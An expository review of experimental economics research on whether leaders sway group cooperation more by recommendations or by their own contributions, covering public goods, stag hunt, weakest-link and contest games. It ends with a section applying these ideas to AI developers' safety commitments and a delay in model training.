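Settling the matter would require one experiment that varies only the kind of message a leader sends. Some groups would receive only her planned contribution, and others only her suggestion for everyone. In a third condition, she would send a fixed sentence suggesting that everyone give 25 tokens and stating that each member would then earn 40. In a fourth, she would write freely. If the fixed sentence worked as well as free text, leaders' own words would add nothing to the recommendation and the arithmetic. Koukoumelis and colleagues chose free text because they wanted people to express their own view of the game, and they cite earlier work arguing that ready-made messages miss part of the effect of communication.

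Such an experiment would have to be larger than any in the table. If groups varied as much as they did in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pooled data, an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two kinds of message would require roughly 27 to 50 groups per condition, or 430 to 800 participants across all four conditions.

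## Leaders who both speak and act

A leader who recommends a contribution also has to choose her own, which her followers may or may not learn. In the Jena experiment, followers saw the contributions without names, so they could not tell whether a writer had followed her own advice. Houser and colleagues appointed leaders who could suggest non-binding contributions, and varied how easily the others could see what the leader gave.

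Suggestions encouraged cooperation in every treatment. When the leader's behaviour was easy to see, both she and her followers were more likely to do what she suggested. These groups cooperated significantly more, earned more, and had less variation in what their members gave.

*Leadership and Social Cooperation* (Padgitt 2008), a dissertation by one of the co-authors that apparently describes the same experiment, explains the design by noting that earlier experiments had the leader move first, but in many institutions everyone acts at the same time. So the followers probably chose their own contributions before learning what a visible leader had given, whereas Ada's group saw her 10 tokens first. If so, the leader's contribution could influence followers only in later rounds.

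That still gives her a reason to follow her own advice. With the Jena payoffs, a leader who suggests contributing 25 tokens but keeps her own ends up worse off if the others notice and then withhold more than 37.5 tokens in total, or about 4 each per round for three rounds. A leader whose contribution stays hidden risks less, because nobody can blame her in particular.

Visibility changed the behavior of both leaders and followers, which makes the followers' response hard to interpret. Conditional cooperators might have contributed more simply because the leader did, even if visibility did not increase their trust in her suggestions.

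Differences within groups are similarly smaller when a leader contributes first. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pooled data, the standard deviation of contributions within a group was about 19% of the endowment without a leader and 2 to 3 percentage points lower with one. That reduction is no longer significant if either Eisenkopf and Walter's experiment or the one by Güth and colleagues is excluded. Even a modest reduction could encourage conditional cooperators to keep giving.

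### Recommendations in place of an example

In *Words and deeds*, Eisenkopf (2020) studied leaders who contributed before the others and leaders who made recommendations. Students at the University of Konstanz played 20 rounds in groups of three, with 100 points per round and a q of 0.5, according to Eisenkopf and Kölpin. Groups without a leader gave 30.1% of their endowments, and groups whose leader contributed first gave 60.7%.

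These two conditions had 24 groups in total. The same rough calculation as for the other small experiments gives a standard error of 8 to 11 points for the 31-point gain, so the gain is about three times its standard error.

The averages imply that players earned 115 points per round without a leader and 130 with one, out of a possible 150. Leaders earned less than their followers, but they were not necessarily worse off than players who had no leader. A leader who gave c<sub>L</sub> points on average earned

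$$100 - c_L + 0.5 \times 182.1 = 191 - c_L$$

where 182.1 is the average total in the pot. She did better than a player in a leaderless group as long as she gave less than about 76 points.

Recommending a contribution would spare a leader the sacrifice of leading by example. In *Pre-election communication in public good games with endogenous leaders*, Bruttel, Eisenkopf and Nithammer (2024) count the Konstanz experiment, Eisenkopf and Walter's experiment, and the ones in Berlin and Jena among those in which simple recommendations could largely replace leading by example. They name Dannenberg's experiment as one that did not confirm the effect.

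Even if a recommendation can replace an example, the two together might still achieve more than either alone. Suppose a recommendation alone had brought the Konstanz groups to 55%. Using both might leave contributions near 61% if they give followers the same reassurance, or raise them to about 86% if the two gains add up. A result closer to the lower figure seems more likely, because a follower who already expects the others to give 60 points learns little from seeing the leader give 60, though she would learn more if she doubted the recommendation.

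Management researchers call the fit between a leader's words and deeds behavioural integrity. Eisenkopf and Kölpin cite a meta-analysis by Simons and colleagues (2015) in which it correlates strongly with employees' trust and with their willingness to do more than their jobs require. Such correlations can't establish that keeping one's word produces trust, because a manager with cooperative staff may find it easier to do what she promised.

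### Messages before a vote

Bruttel and colleagues studied both what leaders said and what the same leaders then did. They divided 144 participants in Potsdam into 36 groups of four, and each group played once. Each participant had 100 points, and the researchers multiplied everything in the pot by 1.6. The leader contributed first. After the others had contributed, she decided how much of the pot to take, and the three followers shared the rest equally.

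Before this, every group member wrote a message saying how she would act as leader and what the others should do. All four read the messages and then ranked the members, including themselves, by giving them 3, 2, 1 and 0 votes. The computer picked one member's ranking, and each vote in it gave a one-in-six chance of becoming leader. Because only one person's ranking counted, nobody had a reason to vote tactically.

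The computer announced the winner only at the end. Each participant first decided what she would give as leader. She then saw what each of the other three would give as leader and decided how much to contribute under each of them. Finally, she decided how much of the pot to take if she was the leader. The researchers therefore observed all 144 participants as both leader and follower.

The leader's power over the pot makes following her risky. On average, participants gave 84 points as leaders and 67 as followers, which makes a pot of about 456 points. Each follower ends up with about 147 points if the leader splits the pot equally, but only 33 if she takes it all, which leaves her with 472. In 75% of cases, though, the leader gave each follower at least what the followers had contributed on average, and in 59% her share of the pot was no larger than her share of the contributions.

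### What followers did with the messages

Voters responded to what the candidates wrote. Bruttel and colleagues scored each candidate from 0 to 6 based on how the other three ranked her, and counted how many words in her message referred to fairness ("equal", "quarter", "share") or to the gains from cooperation ("100", "160", "640"). Relative to the other candidates' messages, each extra fairness word was associated with a score 0.34 points higher, and each extra word about the gains with a score 0.31 points higher. Controlling for message length reduces these figures to about 0.24 and 0.22. Candidates who wrote longer messages also scored higher. Together, all the message measures account for about 30% of the variation in candidates' scores.

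The same measures account for only 13% of the differences in followers' contributions. When Bruttel and colleagues added the leader's contribution, the share rose to 50%, and no feature of the messages remained statistically significant. Followers gave about half a point more for every point the leader gave, plus about 9 more if the leader gave all 100, though the evidence for this bonus is weaker (p = 0.075). A leader who gave 100 could therefore expect about 35 points more from each follower than a leader who gave 50, and about 14 more than one who gave 90.

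This matching rate of about a half avoids a problem in the pooled estimates from repeated games, because leaders in Potsdam chose before they had seen anyone contribute. But all four members of a group had read the same messages. A message that persuaded the whole group to cooperate would have raised both the leader's and the followers' contributions, and the matching rate would then overstate the effect of the leader's example.

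Bruttel and colleagues conclude that "language cannot make up for lack of action", which goes further than their test. They estimated the effect of a message across all levels of the leader's contribution, and did not check whether a good message helped more when the leader gave little. Voting and contributing also differ in more than what participants knew at the time, since a vote costs nothing and requires comparing candidates, whereas a contribution costs money. Having some groups contribute without seeing the leader's contribution would show whether participants relied less on her words because they had seen what she gave or because they had money at stake.

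### Which signal told followers more

Contributing first is a sacrifice in the standard game, but a Potsdam leader gave up nothing. She controlled the pot, so she could put in 100 points and take out 160 even if nobody else contributed. A purely selfish leader would contribute everything and then keep the whole pot, so followers should not have been able to infer from a leader's contribution whether she would share.

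The estimates by Bruttel and colleagues allow a rough check of whether leaders who contributed everything divided the pot more fairly. Participants who gave 100 as leaders were about 22 percentage points less likely than those who gave 90 to at least compensate their followers for their average contribution, and about as likely as those who gave 50. By the other measure, which compares the leader's share of the pot with her share of the contributions, those who gave 100 were about 19 points more likely to be fair than those who gave 50. But that measure lets a leader take more when she has put in more, so a large contribution makes it easier to pass. Followers who gave extra to leaders who contributed everything were therefore rewarding a contribution that was a poor guide to how those leaders would divide the pot.

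About 40% of participants gave less than 100 as leaders, although this could only cost them money. Some may have misunderstood the game or expected to share the pot whatever happened. Followers may have made the same mistake and so treated the leader's contribution as a sacrifice.

The messages did contain some information about fairness. Each fairness word went with a 5.5-point higher chance that a leader's share of the pot was no larger than her share of the contributions (p = 0.048). Each also went with a 2.3-point higher chance that she compensated her followers, but this is not significant. Both figures are higher, at 9.5 and 7.1 points, for messages without words such as "if" and "would". Bruttel and colleagues suggest that a leader who promises to share equally if everyone gives 100 has left herself an excuse. Voters and followers ignored the difference between conditional and unconditional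 promises, but it may not be real, because the estimates of how much conditional words weaken a promise are not significant (p = 0.29 and p = 0.11).

Fairness words and conditional words in leaders' messages together account for only about 3% of the differences in how fairly leaders behaved. The researchers also chose which words to count after seeing which ones the participants used most, and counting words does not distinguish a promise to share 640 points from a plan to keep them.

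### When the words and the deed conflict

Ada recommends 25 tokens and gives 10. Her followers might give as much as they would if she had given 10 without a recommendation. They might give less because she misled them, or more if the recommendation still reminds them of what everyone could earn.

The Potsdam estimates come closest to the first possibility. Among leaders who contributed the same amount, those with elaborate messages could expect about as much from their followers as those with plain ones. But participants played the game only once, and they read the messages before anyone could break a promise. In Berlin, where a leader's record accumulated over 20 rounds, players gave less often after a broken announcement.

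Duffy and Feltovich (2006), in *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, had participants play simple two-player games with partners who changed from round to round. One player could send a message about what she intended to do, and the other could also see what the sender had done in the previous round with a different partner. The message and the past action reinforced each other when they matched, but a message announcing cooperation had less effect if the sender had just failed to cooperate.

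A bad record doesn't prove that the sender is lying now, because she may not have promised her previous partner anything. Duffy and Feltovich therefore also let some players see the sender's previous message and check whether she had kept her word. The senders still chose both their messages and their actions, so those whose actions contradicted their messages may have differed from the rest in other ways.

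When the leader works for the experimenters, they can vary the leader's words and deeds separately. Bryan and Walbek (1970), in *Preaching and Practicing Generosity*, had children watch a model who won prizes in a game and could give some of them to charity. The model either gave or kept the winnings, and urged either generosity or greed. The children's own donations followed the model's actions, and the model's words made little difference to them. The words did affect what the children told others to do. A child who had seen someone praise giving but keep the winnings therefore tended to keep their own winnings and tell others to give.

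This is good evidence that people can learn what to say from a leader's words and what to do from her deeds. It is weaker evidence about cooperation in groups. The children gave to a charity rather than a common pot, so the model's donation did not make their own more worthwhile. Adults may also react more strongly to hypocrisy, especially when it costs them money.

Bruttel and colleagues cite an experiment by Eisenkopf and Bächtiger (2013) in which participants could talk before drawing on a common resource. False promises could lead to particularly unequal outcomes, because those who believed them contributed a lot and got little back. In the Berlin experiment, by contrast, followers who believed a false announcement still gained from each other's contributions. The difference arises partly because a Berlin leader could keep only her own €10, while a Potsdam leader could take what everyone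 else had put in.

### How a deed can prove that the words are sincere

A deed can make a message more credible in several ways, and the most familiar is by showing that the leader means what she says. Suppose that a share s of leaders are sincere, and that all of them contribute. An insincere leader makes the same contribution with probability r. A follower who sees the contribution should then believe that the leader is sincere with probability

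$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,r}$$

If half of all leaders are sincere and always contribute, and insincere leaders contribute only 20% of the time, then seeing a leader contribute raises the probability that the leader is sincere from 50% to 83%. If insincere leaders also always contribute, the probability stays at 50%. An announcement that costs nothing is close to the second case, because an insincere leader can say the same thing as a sincere one.

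The deed is therefore informative only if an insincere leader would find it too expensive. But even an insincere leader can profit from giving first if her followers match enough of her contribution, particularly early in a long game. The same contribution in the last round would be much stronger evidence that she is sincere. In Potsdam, r should have been close to 1, because contributing cost the leader nothing. Followers responded anyway, which suggests that they do not judge deeds only by what they cost.

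Pay can also change how people interpret a leader's effort. *Leading By Example: The Effect of the Leader's Contract on Following* reports an experiment in which followers worked harder when the leader did, but responded less when the leader's contract had stronger performance pay or a higher fixed salary. The effect of performance pay fits the formula, since a leader who earns more by working hard would do so whether or not she believed in the common goal. The formula doesn't explain the effect of the fixed salary, which the leader receives regardless of her effort. Followers may feel that a leader with a high salary owes them more effort, and so see less reason to work harder in return.

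### How a deed can keep the leader from overstating

A leader who knows that others will see what she does may also choose her words more carefully. In Berlin, leaders announced much larger contributions than leaders who had to go first made. In the experiment by Houser and colleagues, leaders were more likely to follow their own suggestions when others could see what they did, which could mean that they gave more or suggested less. Since groups that could see the leader's actions also cooperated more overall, lower suggestions are unlikely to explain all of the difference.

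Leaders sometimes restrain themselves even when they have taken no action that their words must match. In the joint investment game in *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), leaders held back some advice to protect their credibility. This requires followers who can later find out whether the advice was good, so it works better in a lasting relationship than in a single encounter.

Restraint isn't always good for the group, as the inflated announcements in Berlin showed. Levy and colleagues also found that followers treat a leader's suggestion as an upper bound, so a modest suggestion can hold people back. An honest leader who plans to give 10 tokens and suggests 10 may get less from generous followers than a leader who suggests 25 and gives 10, though only until the group stops believing the second leader.

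One experiment could measure sincerity and restraint separately. Every leader would write a recommendation and then contribute before the others. In some groups, everyone would know that the followers will never see the leader's contribution. In the rest, everyone would know that a coin toss after the leader contributes will decide whether the followers see it. Leaders in these groups would write and contribute without knowing how the coin will land, so any difference between the groups that see the contribution and those that don't must come from the followers. Comparing what leaders write and give with and without the coin toss would show how much the prospect of being seen restrains them.

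### How a deed can show that the act is worth doing

In the standard public goods game, everyone knows the return on contributions, so nobody needs the leader to tell them whether giving helps the group. Outside the laboratory, people often don't know, and a leader who knows more may have a reason to exaggerate the benefits.

Suppose a group has four players and only the leader knows whether q is 0.4 or 0.1. If it is 0.1, each token in the pot earns the group only 0.4 tokens, so contributing wastes money. The leader still gains 0.1 for every token the others put in, so she would like them to give in either case, and they learn nothing from her recommendation. But if she has to give first and q is 0.4, she breaks even when each follower adds half a token for every one of hers, which is feasible. If q is 0.1, each follower would have to add three. A selfish leader would give only when q is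 0.4, so her followers can infer the return from her contribution.

Jack and Recalde's experiment in Bolivia offers some support for this, because people who had not inspected the schoolbooks reacted more strongly to the president's contribution than people who had.

The clearest evidence comes from *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, 2018), which studied a campaign to install solar panels on homes in 58 US towns with 1.4 million residents in total. Volunteers known as solar ambassadors all promoted the panels to their neighbours, but only some had installed panels through the campaign themselves. The ambassadors who had installed panels through the campaign recruited 62.8% more residents than those who had not.

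The ambassadors chose whether to install panels, so this comparison is open to selection bias, as is usual with volunteer leaders. Enthusiastic ambassadors may be more likely both to buy panels and to knock on doors. Towns also differ in ways that affect both ambassadors and residents, such as the number of suitable roofs or the price of electricity. These differences between ambassadors and towns probably explain some of the 62.8%.

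Kraft-Todd and colleagues therefore ran three survey experiments with 1,805 participants, randomly varying whether the ambassador that participants read about had installed solar panels. Participants again responded better to the ambassador who had installed them. They also thought this ambassador believed more strongly in the value of solar panels, and the researchers attribute the effect to this perception, based on their analysis. The experiments found the same effect for other behaviours that few people practise.

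This explanation combines sincerity with evidence that the act is worth doing. Installing panels shows that the ambassador believes her own advice, and a resident who thinks she has looked into the matter then has a reason to believe it too. Residents who doubted her judgement could be sure of her sincerity and still not want the panels. Residents could also take her word more seriously because she can now describe the costs and the installation from experience. That would help a real ambassador at the door but should matter less in a survey where everyone reads a short description.

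The survey experiments are better evidence than the field data that the ambassador's deed changes people's minds, but they measure what participants say they would do. The field data count panels on roofs, but the ambassadors who had panels were not chosen at random. Offering free installation to randomly chosen ambassadors would fix this selection problem, but neighbours who knew the panels were free would learn little from them about what the ambassador believed. Offering a discount instead would be a better test, since the ambassadors would still have to pay part of the cost.

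## How the type of game changes the weight of words and deeds

A solar ambassador who has panels on her own roof shows her neighbours that she believes her own advice. How much such proof followers need depends on what a leader could gain by misleading them, which varies by game.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give an example in which words can be enough without proof. A company called Rayco can give Sally either a demanding job or an easy one, and only she knows how able she is. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, so Rayco can just ask her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she would want it whatever her ability, she would claim to be able in any case, and Rayco would learn nothing from her claim.

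In strict theory, a listener can always ignore talk. If he does, the speaker has no reason to say one thing rather than another, so he is right to ignore her. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people who share a language behave like this. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

### Two tests of a costless promise

Listeners can judge a leader's message about what she will do in two ways. The message is self-committing if she would want to carry it out once they believed it. It is self-signalling if she wants them to believe it when it is true and not when it is false.

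Farrell and Rabin apply both tests to a prisoner's dilemma in which Susan and Roberto choose how hard to work on a joint project. Each cell lists Susan's earnings first and Roberto's second.

| | Roberto works hard | Roberto slacks |
|---|---|---|
| Susan works hard | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Susan slacks | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Susan promises to work hard. If Roberto believes her, he earns 8 by slacking and 7 by working hard, so he slacks. Susan then earns 6 if she slacks too and 5 if she keeps her promise. If he worked hard instead, she would earn 8 by slacking and 7 by keeping her promise. She earns more by breaking the promise in both cases, so it is not self-committing.

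Susan's promise to work hard is not self-signalling either. Roberto's hard work raises her earnings from 6 to 8 if she intends to slack, and from 5 to 7 if she intends to work hard. She wants him to believe her whatever she intends, so he learns nothing from her promise. A leader's announcement in a public goods game fails both tests for the same reasons, as long as all the players are selfish.

The game theorist Robert Aumann used a different game, a version of the stag hunt, to argue that the first test is not enough. Artemis and Calliope each choose to hunt stag or rabbits. They can catch a stag only together, and if both hunt rabbits, they get in each other's way.

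| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Artemis promises to hunt stag. If Calliope believes her, Calliope earns 9 by hunting stag and 8 by hunting rabbits, so she hunts stag too. Artemis then earns 9 by keeping her promise and 8 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing. But it is not self-signalling, because Artemis would make the same promise even if she intended to hunt rabbits. She would then earn 8 if Calliope hunted stag and 7 if Calliope competed with her for rabbits.

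Calliope has a lot to lose if she hunts stag and Artemis does not. If she thinks that Artemis will hunt stag with probability p, she earns 9p on average by hunting stag and 7 + p by hunting rabbits, so she should hunt stag only if p is at least 7/8. Aumann concluded that Artemis's promise should not change what Calliope does. Farrell and Rabin find his argument forceful but suspect that talk would still help the two hunters coordinate a good deal. One reason to agree with them is that Artemis gains only one point from a successful lie and would gain another by then keeping her word, so she has a motive to lie only if she doubts that Calliope will believe her.

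Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found some support for both sides in experiments with simple two-player games of this type. Talking beforehand moved players towards the outcome that was better for both, but it was less effective when players wanted their opponent to make a particular choice regardless of their own, as Artemis does.

The prisoner's dilemma also looks different if the players are conditional cooperators. Farrell and Rabin mention evidence that people who play it for moderate stakes often want to cooperate if the other does. Suppose that both players dislike each point of inequality, in either direction, as much as losing 0.9 points, as in the earlier examples of Eisenkopf and Kölpin's model. The game then becomes:

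| | Roberto works hard | Roberto slacks |
|---|---|---|
| Susan works hard | 7, 7 | 2.3, 5.3 |
| Susan slacks | 5.3, 2.3 | 6, 6 |

If Roberto believes Susan's promise, he works hard because that earns him 7 rather than 5.3, and she keeps it for the same reason. If she intends to slack, she would rather he slacked too, because she then earns 6 rather than 5.3, so she doesn't want to mislead him. Her promise passes both tests. But a free rider could make the same promise while intending to slack, so its value to Roberto depends on how likely he thinks Susan is to be a free rider. The same promise can therefore persuade people in one group but not in another, even though the game is the same.

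### Messages and past actions in three games

*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000; published in a journal in 2002) compared words and deeds as signals in three games. The experiment had 13 sessions of 20 people, most of them undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Players had a new partner in each of a game's ten rounds, so they couldn't build trust with a particular person. Each point they earned gave them a 1% chance of winning a dollar.

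| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, the other defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 70 each | 10 and 80 | 40 each |
| Stag hunt | 70 each | 10 and 55 | 55 each |
| Chicken | 70 each | 50 and 80 | 40 each |

In this stag hunt, unlike in Aumann's, a player who defects earns 55 whatever her partner does, so she gains nothing by persuading him to cooperate. A promise to cooperate is therefore both self-committing and self-signalling.

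In chicken, each player wants to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects. A threat to defect is self-committing, because the player who makes it will want to carry it out if her partner believes it and backs down. But it is not self-signalling, because she would like him to back down even if she plans to cooperate, since she then earns 70 instead of 50.

In some sessions, players learned nothing about their partners. In others, one randomly chosen member of each pair told the other which action she planned to take. In the remaining sessions, one member saw what the other had done in the previous round with a different partner. Both kinds of signal began in the second round.

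| Game | Cooperation without signals | Cooperation with messages | Cooperation with past actions visible | Messages that matched the sender's action | Past actions that matched the next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 22% | 40% | 40% | 63% | 72% |
| Stag hunt | 61% | 84% | 76% | 89% | 80% |
| Chicken | 54% | 56% | 63% | 54% | 67% |

Duffy and Feltovich conclude that messages have more influence than past actions in the stag hunt, and less in the other two games. The last two columns are consistent with this. Messages were most accurate in the stag hunt, where nobody gains by lying, while the accuracy of past actions varied less between games.

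The effects on cooperation are less clear. Messages and past actions raised it equally in the prisoner's dilemma, and the two did not differ significantly in any game in how much people cooperated or earned together. Each figure comes from only three to five sessions, which Duffy and Feltovich rightly treat as the independent observations. The best-supported differences are between having a signal and having none. Compared with no signal, messages significantly raised joint earnings in the stag hunt, past actions did so in chicken, and both did so in the prisoner's dilemma.

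Their response counts explain the tie in the prisoner's dilemma. People cooperated 60% of the time after seeing that their partner had just cooperated, and 50% of the time after a promise to cooperate. Cooperative actions were more convincing than promises, but rarer. About two thirds of the messages promised cooperation, while only 41% of the visible past actions were cooperative. Senders kept 51% of their promises to cooperate, about the same share as leaders in Berlin.

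A player's past action toward somebody else is a weaker kind of deed than a leader's contribution. It doesn't help the current partner, and the player can still act differently now, so it is mostly a clue to her character. Even when nobody was watching, players cooperated 37% of the time after cooperating in the previous round of the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 16% after defecting. A leader who moves first in a two-player game removes all doubt about her own choice, so the experiment probably understates the effect of leading by example.

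Bracht and Feltovich found a clearer advantage for deeds in a trust game, where an investor decides whether to give money to an allocator, who then decides whether to share the proceeds. Letting the investor see the allocator's previous decision raised cooperation substantially, while a message from the allocator had little effect. The allocator wants the investor's money whether or not she intends to share, so her promise to share is not self-signalling.

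### When the least effort decides the result

Sahin and colleagues found that suggestions and first moves both helped groups a lot in a weakest-link game, where the lowest contribution decides the group's result. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2017), in *Communication, leadership and coordination failure*, tried both in a much harsher version. Their 252 participants at the University of Nottingham formed 63 groups of four, which stayed together for 20 rounds. Each player chose an effort x of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and earned

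$$200 + 6\,x_{\min} - 5\,x$$

where x<sub>min</sub> is the lowest effort in the group. If everyone chooses 40, all earn 240. If everyone chooses 0, all earn 200. But a player who chooses 40 while somebody else chooses 0 earns nothing, so she risks 200 points to gain 40.

Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose either 0 or 40. Choosing 40 is worthwhile only if she is at least 83% sure that all three others will do the same, or about 94% sure of each one if they choose independently. A leader who has already chosen 40 removes the doubt about her own choice but little of the doubt about the others, and a follower still needs to be about 91% sure of each of the other two.

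Dong and colleagues compared two types of leader in groups of four. One type suggested an effort level before all four players chose at the same time, and the other chose their own effort first. A randomly chosen player kept the role of leader for ten rounds. In 28 groups the leader led from the start, and in 30 others the leader took over after ten rounds without one. The remaining five groups never had a leader.

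Of the 35 groups that began without a leader, 32 had a lowest effort of zero by round ten. When 27 of these gained a leader, 48 of their 108 players tried a higher effort in the next round. But by round 20, the lowest effort was zero again in all 27 groups, whichever kind of leader they had.

Leaders did better in new groups, where they were present from the beginning. In round ten, 9 of the 28 groups had a lowest effort above zero, compared with 3 of the 35 groups that had played without a leader. The nine included four of the 14 groups whose leaders made suggestions and five of the 14 whose leaders moved first. With so few groups, a moderate advantage for either method could easily have gone unnoticed. After the leaders lost their role, the number of groups with a lowest effort above zero fell from nine to six at once and to five by round 20.

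In the first round, followers chose higher efforts after suggestions than after first moves, because the suggested efforts were higher. Leaders who made suggestions proposed an effort of 30 on average, and their followers chose 25.2. Leaders who moved first chose 21.4, and their followers chose 19.8. Followers therefore stayed closer to the leader's number when she moved first, and Dong and colleagues report the same tendency across the whole experiment. Leaders who made suggestions chose only 21.4 themselves, and Dong and colleagues expect this gap between words and deeds to have lowered effort later.

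Followers also stated in advance what they would do for every suggestion or effort the leader might choose. Most planned either to match the leader or to choose 0 whatever she did. In the groups with a history of failure, about 30% of followers would have chosen 0 in the first round with a leader even if she had suggested 40, and about 75% would have done so nine rounds later. If each of the three followers has a 30% chance of choosing 0, all three will go along with the leader in only about a third of groups. A single follower who chooses 0 brings the group's lowest effort down to zero, which lowers the earnings of everyone who tried to cooperate. Dong and colleagues calculate that leaders would not have earned more by choosing a higher effort.

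Trying to do better left people worse off than always choosing 0, which would have earned each player 200 points per round. Groups that had a leader for part of the game earned 191 points per player per round, and groups that never had one earned 183.

A leader's words may achieve more than these suggestions did. Dong and colleagues cite an experiment by Brandts and colleagues (2015) with the same payoffs, in which leaders raised effort by writing free-form messages. A leader who can only suggest "40" can't explain why trying is worth the risk. But Brandts and colleagues also let groups elect leaders, and an elected leader may have more influence than one picked at random.

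### When groups compete with each other

In all these games, more cooperation makes the players as a whole better off, but this changes when a group cooperates to beat another one. Heine and Riedl (2025), in *Let's (Not) Escalate This!*, put 360 participants at Maastricht University into groups of four and had pairs of groups compete for a prize over 15 rounds. Each player received 120 tokens a round and could spend them on lottery tickets for her group. A group's chance of winning was its share of all the tickets, and each member of the winning group received 480 tokens.

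The tickets produce nothing. Each group has a 50% chance of winning if nobody buys any, and the same chance if all eight players spend the same amount, in which case they have wasted what they spent.

| Spending by each of the eight players | Average earnings per player |
|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 360 |
| 30 tokens (what selfish players should do) | 330 |
| 90 tokens | 270 |
| 120 tokens | 240 |

Groups in the experiment spent almost three times the selfish prediction, close to the level in the third row. At that level, each group spends about 360 tokens, and another ticket raises its chance of winning by about 0.07 percentage points. That is worth 0.33 tokens to each of the four members, or 1.33 to the group. Within the group, buying tickets is therefore a public goods game with a q of 0.33, in which generous members help the others at their own expense. But the ticket also costs the rival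 group 1.33 tokens, so the eight players together lose its full price.

If both groups overcame free riding completely, and each chose what was best for itself given what the other did, they would spend all their tokens and end up in the last row. Free riding would leave everybody 90 tokens better off. A leader who is good at getting her group to cooperate can therefore do damage, particularly if the rival group has one too.

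Heine and Riedl ran the contest without leaders and with four kinds of leadership, using nine pairs of groups for each. The leader always bought tickets first, in view of her group. In two of the four leadership conditions, she also received the whole prize if her group won, and divided it as she liked. In one condition with this power and one without it, the leaders of the two groups could also chat privately for 45 seconds before each round.

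Followers bought more tickets when the leader bought more, although selfish followers should buy fewer because she has already done part of the work. For each extra token the leader spent, each follower spent 0.2 to 0.5 tokens more in the same round, after adjustment for other influences such as the follower's own spending in the previous round. Leaders who controlled the prize also gave more of it to followers who had spent more.

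These reactions should have raised total spending, but the evidence that they did is weak. Groups whose leaders only went first did not spend significantly more than groups with no leader (p = 0.14). When leaders also divided the prize, the increase was marginally significant (p = 0.095). Heine and Riedl cite another contest experiment, by Loerakker and van Winden (2017), in which leading by example had no significant effect.

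Talk between the rival leaders had a clearer effect. When leaders could only set an example, groups spent significantly less with a chat than without one (p = 0.028), and spending with the chat kept falling over the 15 rounds. It was still not significantly lower than in groups without leaders (p = 0.22). When leaders also controlled the prize, chatting didn't reduce spending at all.

By Farrell and Rabin's tests, a truce should be hard to reach by talking. If the other group buys no tickets, a single ticket wins the prize for certain, so a leader would want the other group to stop buying whatever she plans to do herself. But the groups met 15 times and saw each other's total spending after every round, so a broken truce could bring retaliation. The leaders also could not commit their followers. A leader who had agreed to spend little could pass the agreement on only by buying few tickets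 herself, where her followers could see it. The leaders probably used words to reach agreement between the groups, then used their own purchases to bring their followers into it.

The leaders' messages support this reading, although Heine and Riedl call the analysis exploratory. Leaders who discussed spending 40 tokens or less then spent about 14 tokens less if they could only set an example, and about 21 less if they also controlled the prize. Such messages were more common among leaders who could only set an example. But leaders who already wanted to spend little were probably more likely to propose it, so the messages may reflect their intentions as much as they influenced them.

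In contests between groups, who talks to whom seems to matter more than whether people talk. Heine and Riedl describe an experiment by Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2012) in which a group's strength in a contest depended on its weakest member. Talk between the groups reduced effort and raised earnings, while talk within each group raised effort and reduced earnings. Talk between rivals can also harm outsiders. Farrell and Rabin point out that similar invitations to hold back help competing firms keep prices high, which is why antitrust law discourages them.

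### What favours words and what favours deeds

A leader's words carry most weight when she has nothing to gain by misleading people. The stag hunts of Duffy and Feltovich and of Clark and colleagues both support this, but they tested pairs of players, not a leader with several followers. Words also have an advantage when going first is risky, because a leader who can speak without committing herself will aim higher. Sahin and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both saw this in the first round of weakest-link games, but suggestions gained no lasting lead over first moves in either experiment.

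Deeds matter more when the leader wants to be trusted whether or not she plans to cooperate. The best evidence comes from the trust game, since in the Pittsburgh prisoner's dilemma messages worked as well as past actions. Feltovich worked on both experiments, and in both the deed was something the player had previously done to someone else. For a leader who contributes first to a common pot, the evidence is still the conflicting results from Berlin and Magdeburg.

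Neither words nor deeds help much when followers doubt each other more than they doubt the leader and one holdout can spoil the result. Only Dong and colleagues' experiment found that both fail completely after a history of failure, and its payoffs made cooperation unusually risky. Likewise, only one study, with nine pairs of groups per condition, found that rival leaders who lead by example can talk each other into competing less, while those who control the prize cannot.

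## Safety statements and costly restraint by AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models face a situation much like that of the players in these experiments. Each is safer if the others are careful, but gains by moving fast itself. The companies also lead by both words and deeds. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and asks for a law that would make some of those practices compulsory.

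### Developers as players

A developer that contributes to safety gives up time, revenue or staff instead of the tokens used in experiments, and this somewhat lowers everyone's risk of a disaster caused by an AI system.

| In the experiment | Among AI developers |
|---|---|
| A contribution | Training a model later, keeping it off the market, or moving engineers to safety work |
| What it costs | Revenue and part of the developer's lead |
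| The pot | A lower risk of catastrophe, and more time to prepare |
| The followers | Rival developers in the United States and China |
| What the followers see | Which models are on sale, and whatever the leader discloses about its internal work |
| An announcement | A published policy on when the developer would stop |
| A recommendation | An essay or open letter that urges the whole industry to slow down |

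The two situations are less alike than the table suggests, because a token is worth the same to the group whoever gives it, but the value of a delay depends on who else delays. Suppose three developers would reach a dangerous capability after 10, 12 and 13 months. If only the first waits three months, the capability arrives two months later, because the second developer reaches it in month 12. If only the second waits, the capability arrives no later. If all three wait three months, it arrives three months later. Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a pause by the leader alone can delay a capability by at most a few months.

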